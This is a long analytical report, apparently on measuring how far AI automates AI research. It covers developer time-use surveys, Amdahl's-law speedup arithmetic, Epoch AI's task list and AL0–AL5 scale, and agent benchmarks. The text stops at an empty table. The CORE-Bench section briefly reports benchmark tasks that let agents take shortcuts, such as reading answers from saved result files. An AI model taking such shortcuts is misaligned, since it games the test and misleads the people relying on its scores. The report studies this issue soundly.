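| Kim and colleagues, data shapers | 33 data scientists, survey | | | Analysis: 25.7% | Data preparation 27.0% |
| Anaconda | 3,493 data professionals, survey | | | Analysis: 13.0% (visualisation) | Data preparation 37.8% |
| Business Over Broadway | Data professionals, survey | | | Coding: 9% (putting models into production) | Data cleaning 23% |
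| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* | One project, approximate hours | 52.5%, including running the pipeline | | Planning: 10% (defining the problem) | Data 12.5% |

Only coding and coordination have a reasonably close counterpart in all three developer studies. Running software tests isn't much like running an experiment that trains a model for days. In the monitoring study, planning mostly meant editing to-do lists and calendars, and designing a system differs from deciding which hypothesis to test. Data preparation belongs partly to coding and partly to analysis, and Chan and colleagues count collecting datasets as part of designing experiments. The developer studies offer almost no evidence on the activities that depend most on research judgment.

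### The same coding speedup with two different splits

Suppose AI speeds up coding and debugging by the same factor for two developers and changes nothing else. The first divides their week among activities as Meyer and colleagues recorded, and the second as the 21-person survey reported. Amdahl's law gives the following speedups.

| Coding and debugging share | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding at no cost |
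|---|---|---|---|
| 21.4% (monitored) | 1.12× | 1.24× | 1.27× |
| 43.0% (survey) | 1.27× | 1.63× | 1.75× |

Instant coding would help the first developer no more than doubling coding speed would help the second. So even if we knew exactly how good AI is at coding, we would still be quite uncertain how much it speeds up the work overall until somebody measured how developers divide their hours. The hypothetical week in the first section, with 45% of its hours spent on coding, resembles the second developer's.

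How coding is defined affects the estimated speedup about as much as the choice of study. In the 21-person survey, making only code writing ten times faster makes the whole week's work 1.35 times as fast. If debugging and running tests also become ten times faster, the week's work is 1.92 times as fast. Meyer and colleagues couldn't tell what developers were doing during the 12.0% of their time spent connected to remote computers. If all of it was coding, the first developer's overall speedup would rise from 1.24 to 1.43.

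Estimates vary even more across the wider literature. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), surveys that list activities in detail put active coding at about 11–16% of the week, while another source puts coding at over 60% when it includes related work such as debugging and refactoring. Making coding ten times faster would speed up research overall by a factor of 1.1 if coding takes 11% of the time, and about 2.2 if it takes 60%. *Knowledge Activation* also cites researchers who observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58% of their working time understanding programs. Those hours count as coding only if an AI that writes the program also spares people the need to understand it, which two of Owen's participants doubted.

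### Why recorded hours can be wrong

People remember their hours poorly. In METR's survey, the most common sign of bad data by far was that the low ends of a person's answers added up to at least 150% of their working time. METR removed only the 10 of 359 respondents who gave several kinds of suspicious answer, so an impossible total alone didn't exclude anyone. Asking about a shorter period may help. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about single workdays. But even recent work can be hard to judge. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had shortened the work by 20%, but the work had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

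People are unlikely to remember accurately how they spent a day as fragmented as the ones Meyer and colleagues recorded. Apart from planned meetings, developers spent an average of 0.3 to 2 minutes on an activity before switching, and the most common pattern was a quick look at email while coding. Monitoring software can add up these fragments, but it misses whatever happens away from the keyboard. The developers' workdays averaged 8.4 hours, but they actively used their computers for only 4.3 of those hours. They also paused two or three times an hour for about four minutes, perhaps to answer a colleague, get coffee or think about the code. The software may therefore record a researcher's thinking time as idle time.

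Time spent on experiments is also hard to measure because the machine's hours are easy to mistake for the person's. JetBrains' *Data Science*, a survey by a maker of programming tools, found that most respondents spent up to 20 hours a week training models, but this may include training that ran overnight. Elapsed time can far exceed working time. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) recorded the elapsed time of AI agents trying to improve other AI systems. In six runs aimed at competition mathematics, waiting, submitting results and having them graded took 76–91% of the time. If a person reads papers during such a wait but records the hours as monitoring, estimates based on that diary will overstate the time saved by automating the monitoring, because the reading would still have to be done.

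AI agents now create the same problem for coding. In a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025, some developers found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent worked. METR (2026) considers the recorded times unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, and plans to try time-use studies and better questionnaires.

Owen's interviews suggested that no single breakdown fits every researcher, and the surveys also show large differences in how people spend their time. Kim and colleagues surveyed data scientists and found that 24 "data analyzers" spent 49.1% of their time on analysis, while 27 "platform builders" spent 48.5% building systems to collect data. A third group, with above-average experience, spent 23.0% of its time discussing data with other people. Time use also differs between employers. In the monitoring study,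 two developers at one company spent less than a minute a day on email, while the others averaged 74 minutes.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds, to see how AI tools change the share of time developers spend on each activity. When developers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and reading, and more time prompting, reviewing the output, waiting and sitting idle. A survey that lists only the traditional activities has no category for most of the activities that took more time.

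The 21-person survey has a related problem. Its participants already used AI, most often for writing code, testing and debugging, so the 43% share probably already reflects some speedup. If AI had already doubled the speed of coding and debugging, the same work would have taken 60% of the week without AI. Doing that work ten times faster than before AI would then make the developer 2.2 times as fast overall as without AI, whereas a calculation using the 43% share gives 1.63.

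Logs of conversations with AI don't solve these problems, because they record messages but not how long people spent on them. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimates the human hours behind research with coding agents by assuming how long each message took to write and how much of each reply the person read. The total is 6.8, 24.1 or 60.0 hours under low, middle and high assumptions, respectively. Some replies were missing from the logs, and changing only the reading time assumed for each one from zero to five minutes raises the middle estimate from 20.3 to 36.3 hours.

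### What Chan and colleagues want companies to record

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies track their researchers' hours automatically. They nickname the idea "AI-powered Toggl", after a time-tracking app. An AI system would look at what is on a researcher's screen and assign it to a category. Eight categories cover ordinary research:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments and forming hypotheses
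- running and monitoring experiments
- analysing results
- reading papers
- designing systems
- meetings and collaboration
- setting up tools and infrastructure

Three more categories cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing AI output, and debugging AI behaviour or output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category and track them over the months. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift of time from the first eight categories to these three as strong evidence of automation. The hours spent reviewing would also indicate how much human checking remains.

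This list fits AI research much better than the developer surveys do, and tracking would remove most of the recall error. Tracking wouldn't capture a researcher thinking about a problem on the way home, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and it may miss agents running behind the one window visible on screen. Tracking that starts now also can't recover the share of time each activity took before AI, which the ordinary form of Amdahl's law needs.

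Their second proposal could partly make up for the missing baseline. Staff would regularly report, for each category of task, how much AI speeds them up and how many hours a week it saves. They would also report whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher and how their daily tasks had changed. As the first section explained, averaging speedups gives the right answer when the weights are hours from a week with AI, which the tracker would record. If the tracker showed 20% of hours going to coding, including time spent directing AI and checking its code, and staff correctly reported that AI made them five times faster at it, the researcher speedup on their current mix of work would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8, or 1.8. This result depends on the accuracy of the staff's reports. If the true coding speedup were three, the researcher speedup would be only 1.4.

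Self-reported gains from AI depend heavily on the question. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

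The surveys would be the easier of the two to introduce. Chan and colleagues rate them as highly feasible, with survey fatigue and falling response rates as the main difficulties. METR paid about 70% of its survey participants an average of $200 each, so 500 paid responses to an outside survey would cost roughly $100,000. A survey inside a company would mainly take up employees' working time.

Chan and colleagues rate automatic tracking as moderately feasible, because someone has to write the software and resolve the privacy questions. They suggest outside organisations could build it. Detailed results might also reveal a company's priorities to competitors. The monitoring study of 20 developers addressed privacy by recording when each key was pressed but not which key, keeping the data on participants' own computers during the study, and letting them censor parts of it. A few participants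 censored data, for instance after using online banking.

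## Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks

Chan and colleagues' proposed tracking system would sort researchers' hours into eleven broad categories. One category, running and monitoring experiments, includes both restarting a job that crashed overnight and deciding whether to continue a strange-looking run. AI could take over the restarts long before the decisions. In June 2026, Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho proposed a finer division in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. They listed more than sixty tasks that people do at the companies building the most capable AI models, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Epoch AI published the proposal in a newsletter for more informal writing, whose posts represent only their authors' views.

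Kwon and colleagues wanted better forecasts of when AI will fully automate AI research. Many experts care about that date because they think AI progress would then speed up enormously, which they call an intelligence explosion. Forecasters often extend a trend to predict the date. *Situational Awareness* extended the growth of "effective compute", computing power combined with gains in efficiency, five years ahead. *AI 2027* extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kwon and colleagues object that forecasters rely on these trends because they are easy to measure. An AI that can retrain a small language model in a test may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. With a list of research tasks, forecasters could at least check which parts of the job a test covers.

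### Why the government's database is too coarse

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each requires. Much of the research on AI's effects on work relies on it, according to *AI Impact Review*, a survey of methods published by the O\*NET Center. Economists have used the database to estimate how many American workers language models might affect and how much AI might add to economic growth.

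The closest occupation to an AI researcher in O\*NET is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything the researcher did in the sparse-attention project would fit that description. AI might be able to fix the crash in the retraining script but not choose the research question, and a rater would have to give both the same score. Kwon and colleagues point out that O\*NET's designers had to describe the whole US economy before language models existed, so they could hardly have described a small new profession in more detail.

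Task lists for other occupations have the same problem. For a project called TaskNet, researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their answers into 202 task statements. According to Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, 79 of the statements had no counterpart in O\*NET and another 58 refined existing entries. When the researchers checked both lists against accounts from workers whose interviews they hadn't used, TaskNet covered 89% of the reported tasks and O\*NET covered 79%. Switching from O\*NET to TaskNet raised estimates of AI exposure for some occupations and lowered them for others. A better list for AI research could therefore make the work look either more or less automated.

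### Six categories of work

Kwon and colleagues compiled their list from existing literature and brainstorming, then grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. The result resembles the workflow Owen drew from his interviews, and Owen gave feedback on the proposal. The next table uses the summaries of the categories from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The examples are invented and come from the sparse-attention project.

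| Category | What it covers | Examples from the sparse-attention project | Closest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, how to allocate resources | Choosing long documents over another problem; dropping a variant that keeps failing | Ideation and planning |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Thinking of a new rule for which words to compare; planning a test of memory use | Ideation and planning |
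| Build | Code and datasets | Replacing the attention component; collecting long documents with test questions | Coding and debugging |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Restarting a job that stopped overnight; taking a faulty machine out of the cluster | Running and monitoring |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work by other groups | Finding out why the score fell from 70% to 50%; comparing the result with another group's paper | Analysis and reading |
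| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing up the result; telling colleagues that the shortcut drops the start of a document | Coordination |

The list covers a whole company's work on AI, which is broader than one researcher's week. The Run category, for example, includes monitoring runs and fixing problems as they happen, keeping large clusters of processors healthy and busy, and keeping the systems that serve finished models to users stable and fast. The sparse-attention researcher would never do the last of these, so if we combined the list with time shares from people like that researcher, we would have no hours to assign to it.

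Each subcategory contains individual tasks, such as writing code for experiments, writing a memo that summarises the main findings, and deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the training that a model gets after its main training phase. Kwon and colleagues considered organising the list by stage of model development instead (main training, post-training, and use of the finished model). But writing code for experiments would then appear under several stages, and some tasks wouldn't fit any.

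Epoch AI split a task if it thought AI might automate parts of the task at very different times. It also divided tasks that need research judgment more finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that judgment. This makes sense for a list meant to track automation, but it means that the number of tasks in a category reflects how unevenly Epoch AI expects automation to arrive, not how many hours people spend on the category.

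### The automation scale

Kwon and colleagues rate each task from 0 to 5. The levels have since become known as AL0 to AL5, and Mint uses these labels in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an article on an index that Anthropic built on the scale. The examples below are again invented, and all concern the task of keeping a training run healthy overnight.

| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
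| AL0 | Adds nothing | The researcher watches the run alone |
| AL1 | Helps marginally, for instance with looking things up | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the run's progress, and the researcher deals with every failure |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction | AI reads the logs and drafts a fix, and the researcher decides what to change |
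| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI restarts failed jobs all night and asks the researcher to approve any change to the training settings |
| AL5 | Works autonomously from start to finish, with little or no human involvement | AI repairs two failures by itself and delivers the finished run in the morning |

AL1 to AL4 are degrees of partial automation. AL5 includes full automation but is slightly wider, because the rubric allows a little human involvement. That difference hardly matters while most tasks are at lower levels, but it would matter a great deal once nearly all of them reached AL5. If every task on the list were at AL5 and people still spent 5% of the original hours on them, research would be 20 times as fast. If they spent 2%, it would be 50 times as fast, though the ratings would be the same.

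Mint describes AL5 more strictly, as AI working with no human in the loop. Under that description, AI would also notice the problem and decide what work it required. Epoch AI's list puts choosing the work in separate tasks under Decide, so AI could reach AL5 at monitoring runs while people still chose every run.

### What is known about the ratings

Kwon and colleagues rate each task in a companion document. Their post doesn't total the ratings or rank the categories. They call the ratings, which are their own judgments, "quite subjective" and suggest that companies could develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks.

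Measurements from OpenAI give some idea of how a ranking might look. In November 2026, the company released a second report with the main title *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for serving models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

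Monitoring and launching would both belong to Run, but their success rates differ by 44 percentage points, while those of the three broad categories differ by at most 26. This is good evidence for rating tasks individually, because a single score for Run would be too low for monitoring and too high for launching.

The order of the broad categories is harder to interpret. Owen rated analysis as harder to automate than prototype engineering, while OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at analysis than at building infrastructure. But OpenAI could only measure tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers may have kept the difficult analyses for themselves while delegating both easy and difficult code. OpenAI also cautions that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed as the models improved, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют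 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI's staff still consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising research directions, which suggests that much of Decide would get a low rating.

Success rates can't simply replace the ratings, either. If an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks, someone still has to catch the other 21%, so monitoring looks closer to AL4 than AL5. The successful tasks may also have needed human help. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

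### When 45 of 60 tasks are only 30% of the hours

Kwon and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. This is easy to confuse with the fraction of work it has automated, but the two can differ greatly.

The speedup from automating tasks depends on how much of researchers' time those tasks took, so counting tasks can mislead. Suppose a list has exactly 60 tasks and AI fully automates 45 of them, which had taken 30% of researchers' hours. In a 40-hour week, those 45 tasks took 12 hours, or about 16 minutes each. The other 15 take 28 hours, or nearly two hours each. Research can therefore become at most 40 ÷ 28, or about 1.4, times as fast. Counting tasks would give a limit of four times as fast, because a quarter of the tasks remain, but that assumes every task takes the same time, which here would be 40 minutes a week.

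Counting automated tasks can also mislead about the trend, because the count rises by one however long the task takes. If AI then automates one more task, the share of automated tasks rises from 75% to 77%. The ceiling jumps from 1.4 to 2.2 if that task took 10 hours a week, but barely changes if it took 16 minutes.

The result also depends on how Epoch AI divides the work. Suppose it split one of the 15 remaining tasks into 16 smaller ones because people disagree about when AI will manage each part. AI would then have automated 60% of 75 tasks, which implies a ceiling of 2.5. If Epoch AI instead merged the 45 automated tasks into five broader ones, AI would have automated 25% of the list, which implies a ceiling of 1.3. The true ceiling is 1.4 in both cases, because researchers still spend their week the same way.

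Counting tasks can understate or overstate how much time AI saves. Coding takes many hours, and Owen's interviewees expected AI to automate it early, so a count could understate the savings. If the 45 automated tasks had taken 90% of the hours, the ceiling on the speedup would be 10. But AI tends to manage short tasks before long ones. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the automated tasks are mostly short and no more frequent than the others, a count will overstate the savings.

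OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The list therefore has to be weighted by the hours researchers spent on each task before the automation, as with time shares for whole activities.

### Why the levels can't be averaged

Most tasks are only partially automated, and averaging their levels doesn't measure progress because the numbers on the scale only put the levels in order. A rise in the average from 2.5 to 3.0 therefore has no definite size. The step from AL0 to AL1 may save no time, because at AL1 AI doesn't change how people do the work, while the step from AL4 to AL5 could save every hour that supervision still takes.

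Two hypothetical research groups each have two tasks that originally took equal time. The first group's tasks are at AL1 and AL5, an average of 3, and the second group's are at AL3 and AL4, an average of 3.5. If AL1 saves no time and AL5 saves all of it, the first group works twice as fast as before.

The second group's speedup depends on how much human time AL3 and AL4 leave, which isn't defined in the rubric. If AL3 leaves 60% of the original hours and AL4 leaves 25%, the group needs 42.5% of its old time and works 2.4 times as fast. If the two levels leave 70% and 40%, it needs 55% and works 1.8 times as fast. Both assumptions are plausible. The second group has a higher average than the first either way, but under the second assumption it has gained less from AI.

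A task can also move up a level without taking less time. AL2 covers improvements to parts of a task as well as speedups, so a plotting task could reach AL2 because an assistant makes the plot clearer, even if it saves no time. At AL4 a person still has to supervise and approve the work, which may take longer than expected, as it did for the developers whom Becker and colleagues timed.

To calculate a speedup, somebody would have to measure the fraction rᵢ of the original human time that each task i still takes, including time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. This fraction replaces 1/aᵢ in the formula for Amdahl's law, where each task is weighted by its original share of the time.

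The level is useful as a rough description of who does what, and surveys could establish the typical rᵢ at each level. This value would probably vary between tasks. Approving a repaired training run might take a minute because the run either continues or crashes, whereas approving an analysis could mean repeating much of it.

### Hours, cost and importance

Hours are the right weights for estimating researcher speedup. The hours spent on a task depend on how often it comes up and how long it takes each time. A six-minute task that comes up 50 times a week takes five hours a week, while a 26-hour task that comes up once a quarter averages two. People would struggle to recall such figures for sixty tasks, since METR's respondents had trouble with a much shorter list.

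A company deciding what to automate may care more about cost. Launching a large training run can take little labour but commit a lot of expensive computing, so a mistake there costs much more than wasting the same amount of time on a memo. Cost weights should also include the cost of the AI itself. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices for customers.

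Importance is the hardest weight to measure. Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe may take an afternoon but determine what thousands of processors do for weeks. One way to estimate importance would be to ask researchers what they would give up to keep AI's help. OpenAI asked this about its coding agents as a whole. In answer to separate questions, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the agents for three months. Asking about individual tasks would give rough importance weights, though people might find it much harder to imagine losing AI's help with one task than losing the tools entirely.

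OpenAI first used Epoch AI's list in its September report, which weighted the categories by another measure, the number of tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) its coding agents used in each. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and use for technical help and for monitoring runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

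These figures show what researchers use agents for, which a list of occupations from O\*NET couldn't show. They are much weaker evidence of how far AI has automated each category. An agent can write thousands of lines of code and throw them away, while a useful recommendation about which project to drop fits in a paragraph. Tokens also don't show how much work people still do in a category. If high-level planning made up 1% of tokens, AI might be doing almost none of the planning or a good deal of it.

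### Corrections and missing tasks

Kwon and colleagues call the list a first attempt. They provide a feedback form and ask AI researchers in particular to report tasks that are missing, misclassified or badly described. They want later versions to have sharper descriptions, fewer overlaps and new ratings as AI improves.

The list's biggest weakness is probably that it came from literature and brainstorming. The TaskNet researchers started from workers' own accounts, asked another 318 people to rate the resulting statements for relevance and importance, and tested how well their list covered accounts they had held back. Kwon and colleagues' post describes no comparable test. Doing the same with AI researchers would show how much of their work is missing from Epoch's list, and the importance ratings would be a starting point for the weights.

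Even a complete list of what people do now could become a poor guide to full automation. Kwon and colleagues give the example of memos that summarise findings. If AI systems shared results some other way, AI research could become fully automated while memo writing stayed at AL2. New tasks could also appear, so a company could automate every task on the list and still keep its researchers busy checking agents' work, if nobody had added that checking to the list. Kwon and colleagues also accept that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which would require a different list. Some work may not fit on any list.

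The proposal seems to have attracted little detailed public criticism. A reader's comment under the Epoch AI newsletter agreed that forecasters extrapolate computing power and task lengths because they can measure them, and welcomed the list as a way to reduce this problem. No revised list or new ratings appear to have followed, and none are among the ten most recent publications in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* as of 24 November 2026. The June ratings are probably out of date for at least some tasks. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46%, although researchers may have been giving them different tasks by October.

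## How well AI agents perform each research activity in tests

OpenAI's success rates come from whichever tasks its researchers chose to delegate, whereas in a test every model gets the same task, and testers can give it to people too. The tests from 2025 and 2026 cover the six activities unevenly, with many for coding and almost none for monitoring. Nearly all of them measure whether AI can do a task, not how much sooner a researcher finishes with its help.

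### Making training code run faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

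The 52 is the speedup of a program, not of a researcher or of AI progress. Anthropic warns that the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and considers the comparisons between models and with people more informative. The comparison with people is also a bit loose, because a person who kept working for a week might get well past 4.

Still, this is a big change for performance engineering, which Owen left unrated in 2024 because AI had shown no clear progress at it. The test also suits an AI agent unusually well, because somebody else has set the goal, the agent can measure its progress by running the code, and a failed attempt does little harm.

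OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two similar tests that the company uses. In one, the agent writes and speeds up low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips. In the other, it improves the training of a small language model within limits on time and computing power.

### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench combines reading, coding and running experiments. In its hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code and data with a short description file, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

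In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked whether the high scores were real. They went through the best agents' logs and found 15 errors in the tasks, plus 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file of saved results. They fixed or removed these and added new tasks. On the corrected set of 39, the best agent still scored 100% and the next four each got 38 right, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. They also tried 12 agents on 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, and two agents solved them all.

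Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold and 51.3% with another at the same reasoning setting. A poor result in any of these tests may therefore come from the scaffold.

The agents were much worse at judging whether they had succeeded. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and asked how confident each was in its answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%, and none could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A researcher therefore still has to check every reproduction, even if nine in ten are correct.

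In a small randomised experiment from the same study, people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, with or without an agent. They were about twice as fast with an agent. The true speedup is probably higher, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished.

The gain may have been only a factor of two, on a task that agents do almost perfectly in tests, because the papers in CORE-Bench came with code that somebody had already confirmed would run. That isn't true of papers in general. The people in the experiment also still had to direct the agent and decide whether to trust its results.

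### Debugging research code

OpenAI tests how well AI agents debug by giving them real bugs from its own research experiments. Its researchers eventually fixed every bug, taking hours to days on each, which provides a human comparison. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 still fails some of these tasks.

These are the worst bugs, so AI could still handle most of the debugging in an ordinary week despite these failures. OpenAI dropped an earlier test after finding that some of its problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions, so some of the failures on it were caused by the test itself.

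Some evidence also comes from everyday work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts on one of the main internal help channels also fell. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would have taken two to three days of human work.

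Anthropic chose that case as an illustration, so it gives no success rate. It also involved crashes, which are easy to notice. One of Owen's participants wanted AI to find faults in code that runs without error messages but computes the wrong thing, and there is much less evidence on those faults.

### Monitoring and analysis

No published test appears to compare AI with people at monitoring training runs. OpenAI reported a 79% success rate for monitoring, but with no comparison group. Chan and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that monitoring a large run takes rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

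A proper test would be expensive, because the hardest problems arise in large runs, where a mistake wastes a lot of computing power. Testers could instead replay the records of old runs to see when an agent would have stepped in, but the records can't show what effect its intervention would have had.

Analysis has no good separate test either. AI systems already help by drawing graphs and finding patterns across runs, but CORE-Bench tests only one small part of analysis, extracting the right number. Nadgir and colleagues examined 56 failures, and the most common cause was a wrong metric or computation, in 18 of them. The agents only had to report numbers, not interpret them. In the sparse-attention project, an agent might correctly report that the score fell from 70% to 50% and still not know whether to abandon the method. The best evidence on how well agents interpret results comes from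 tests of whole projects.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Judgment about research ideas can be tested using old papers, because they record which ideas worked. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas for the same research goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The task was to predict which idea had scored better on most of the benchmarks, given only a description of each.

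Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. It chose correctly 77% of the time. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same tool.

Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five per topic, judged 45 of the pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best researcher on each topic, picked afterwards by their score on these same pairs, would have given 27 correct judgments in total. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment and worked from summaries of other people's ideas, so someone who had just spent a month on the problem might do better.

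A model could do well on this test by picking whichever idea looks more impressive. Wen and colleagues checked for such biases by splitting the pairs of ideas in many ways, for instance by whether the more mathematical idea had won. The system slightly favoured complicated and specialised ideas, but it remained mostly accurate when the simpler or less specialised idea had won.

They also tried 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have seen. The system got 21 (63.6%) right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence.

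Researchers took 103.4 hours on average to carry out one of the unpublished ideas. To show how much time such predictions would save, the table gives the average time until a researcher has tried the idea that works. It assumes that exactly one of two ideas works, that each takes 103.4 hours to try, and that the researcher starts with the one the AI predicts will work.

| Accuracy of the first choice | Average hours | Speedup over a coin toss |
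|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 155 | 1.0× |
| 63.6% (unpublished pairs) | 141 | 1.1× |
| 77% (full test set) | 127 | 1.2× |

The savings would be larger with a longer list of candidates, or if the human researchers would otherwise have given up after one failure.

Two later studies extend the approach. One of them, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that cheaper models with special training match or beat the most capable general models at comparing research ideas in language processing. The study didn't measure how much this helps people choose what to work on.

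*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to that. It draws on more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings. Giving the models findings from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings of new experiments by 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. When the models helped choose experiments over several rounds with a fixed budget, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with those findings. Adding the findings could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. Some of what people call research taste may therefore be memory of past experiments, and AI companies have plenty of records of those.

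### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller decision: what to do next in a research session. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

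At moments when researchers had chosen badly, a judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the human choice 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If Mythos Preview typically has the better idea 64% of the time when the researcher's choice was poor and 20% of the time when it was good, it would have the better idea at least half the time overall only if at least about 68% of the researcher's choices were poor. This seems unlikely for a competent researcher. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can recognise when its suggestion is better. Because all the models faced the same moments, the test does show progress between them, although a Claude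 judge may share some of their blind spots.

A larger experiment at Anthropic tested a whole chain of such decisions. Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing.

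The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is evidence that they can plan. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size companies deploy. The agents could also always use a score to check whether an idea had helped, which researchers can't do for most questions.

### Two unpublished projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tested agents without that number. The team used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the results. They gave an agent each paper's central question. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

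The first question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, consist of separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

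Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had five days (later extended to six), $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting processors, and full use of a computer and the web. They could start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in only to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline, and ask for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The table below shows how well the agents did at each activity.

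| Activity | What the agents did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
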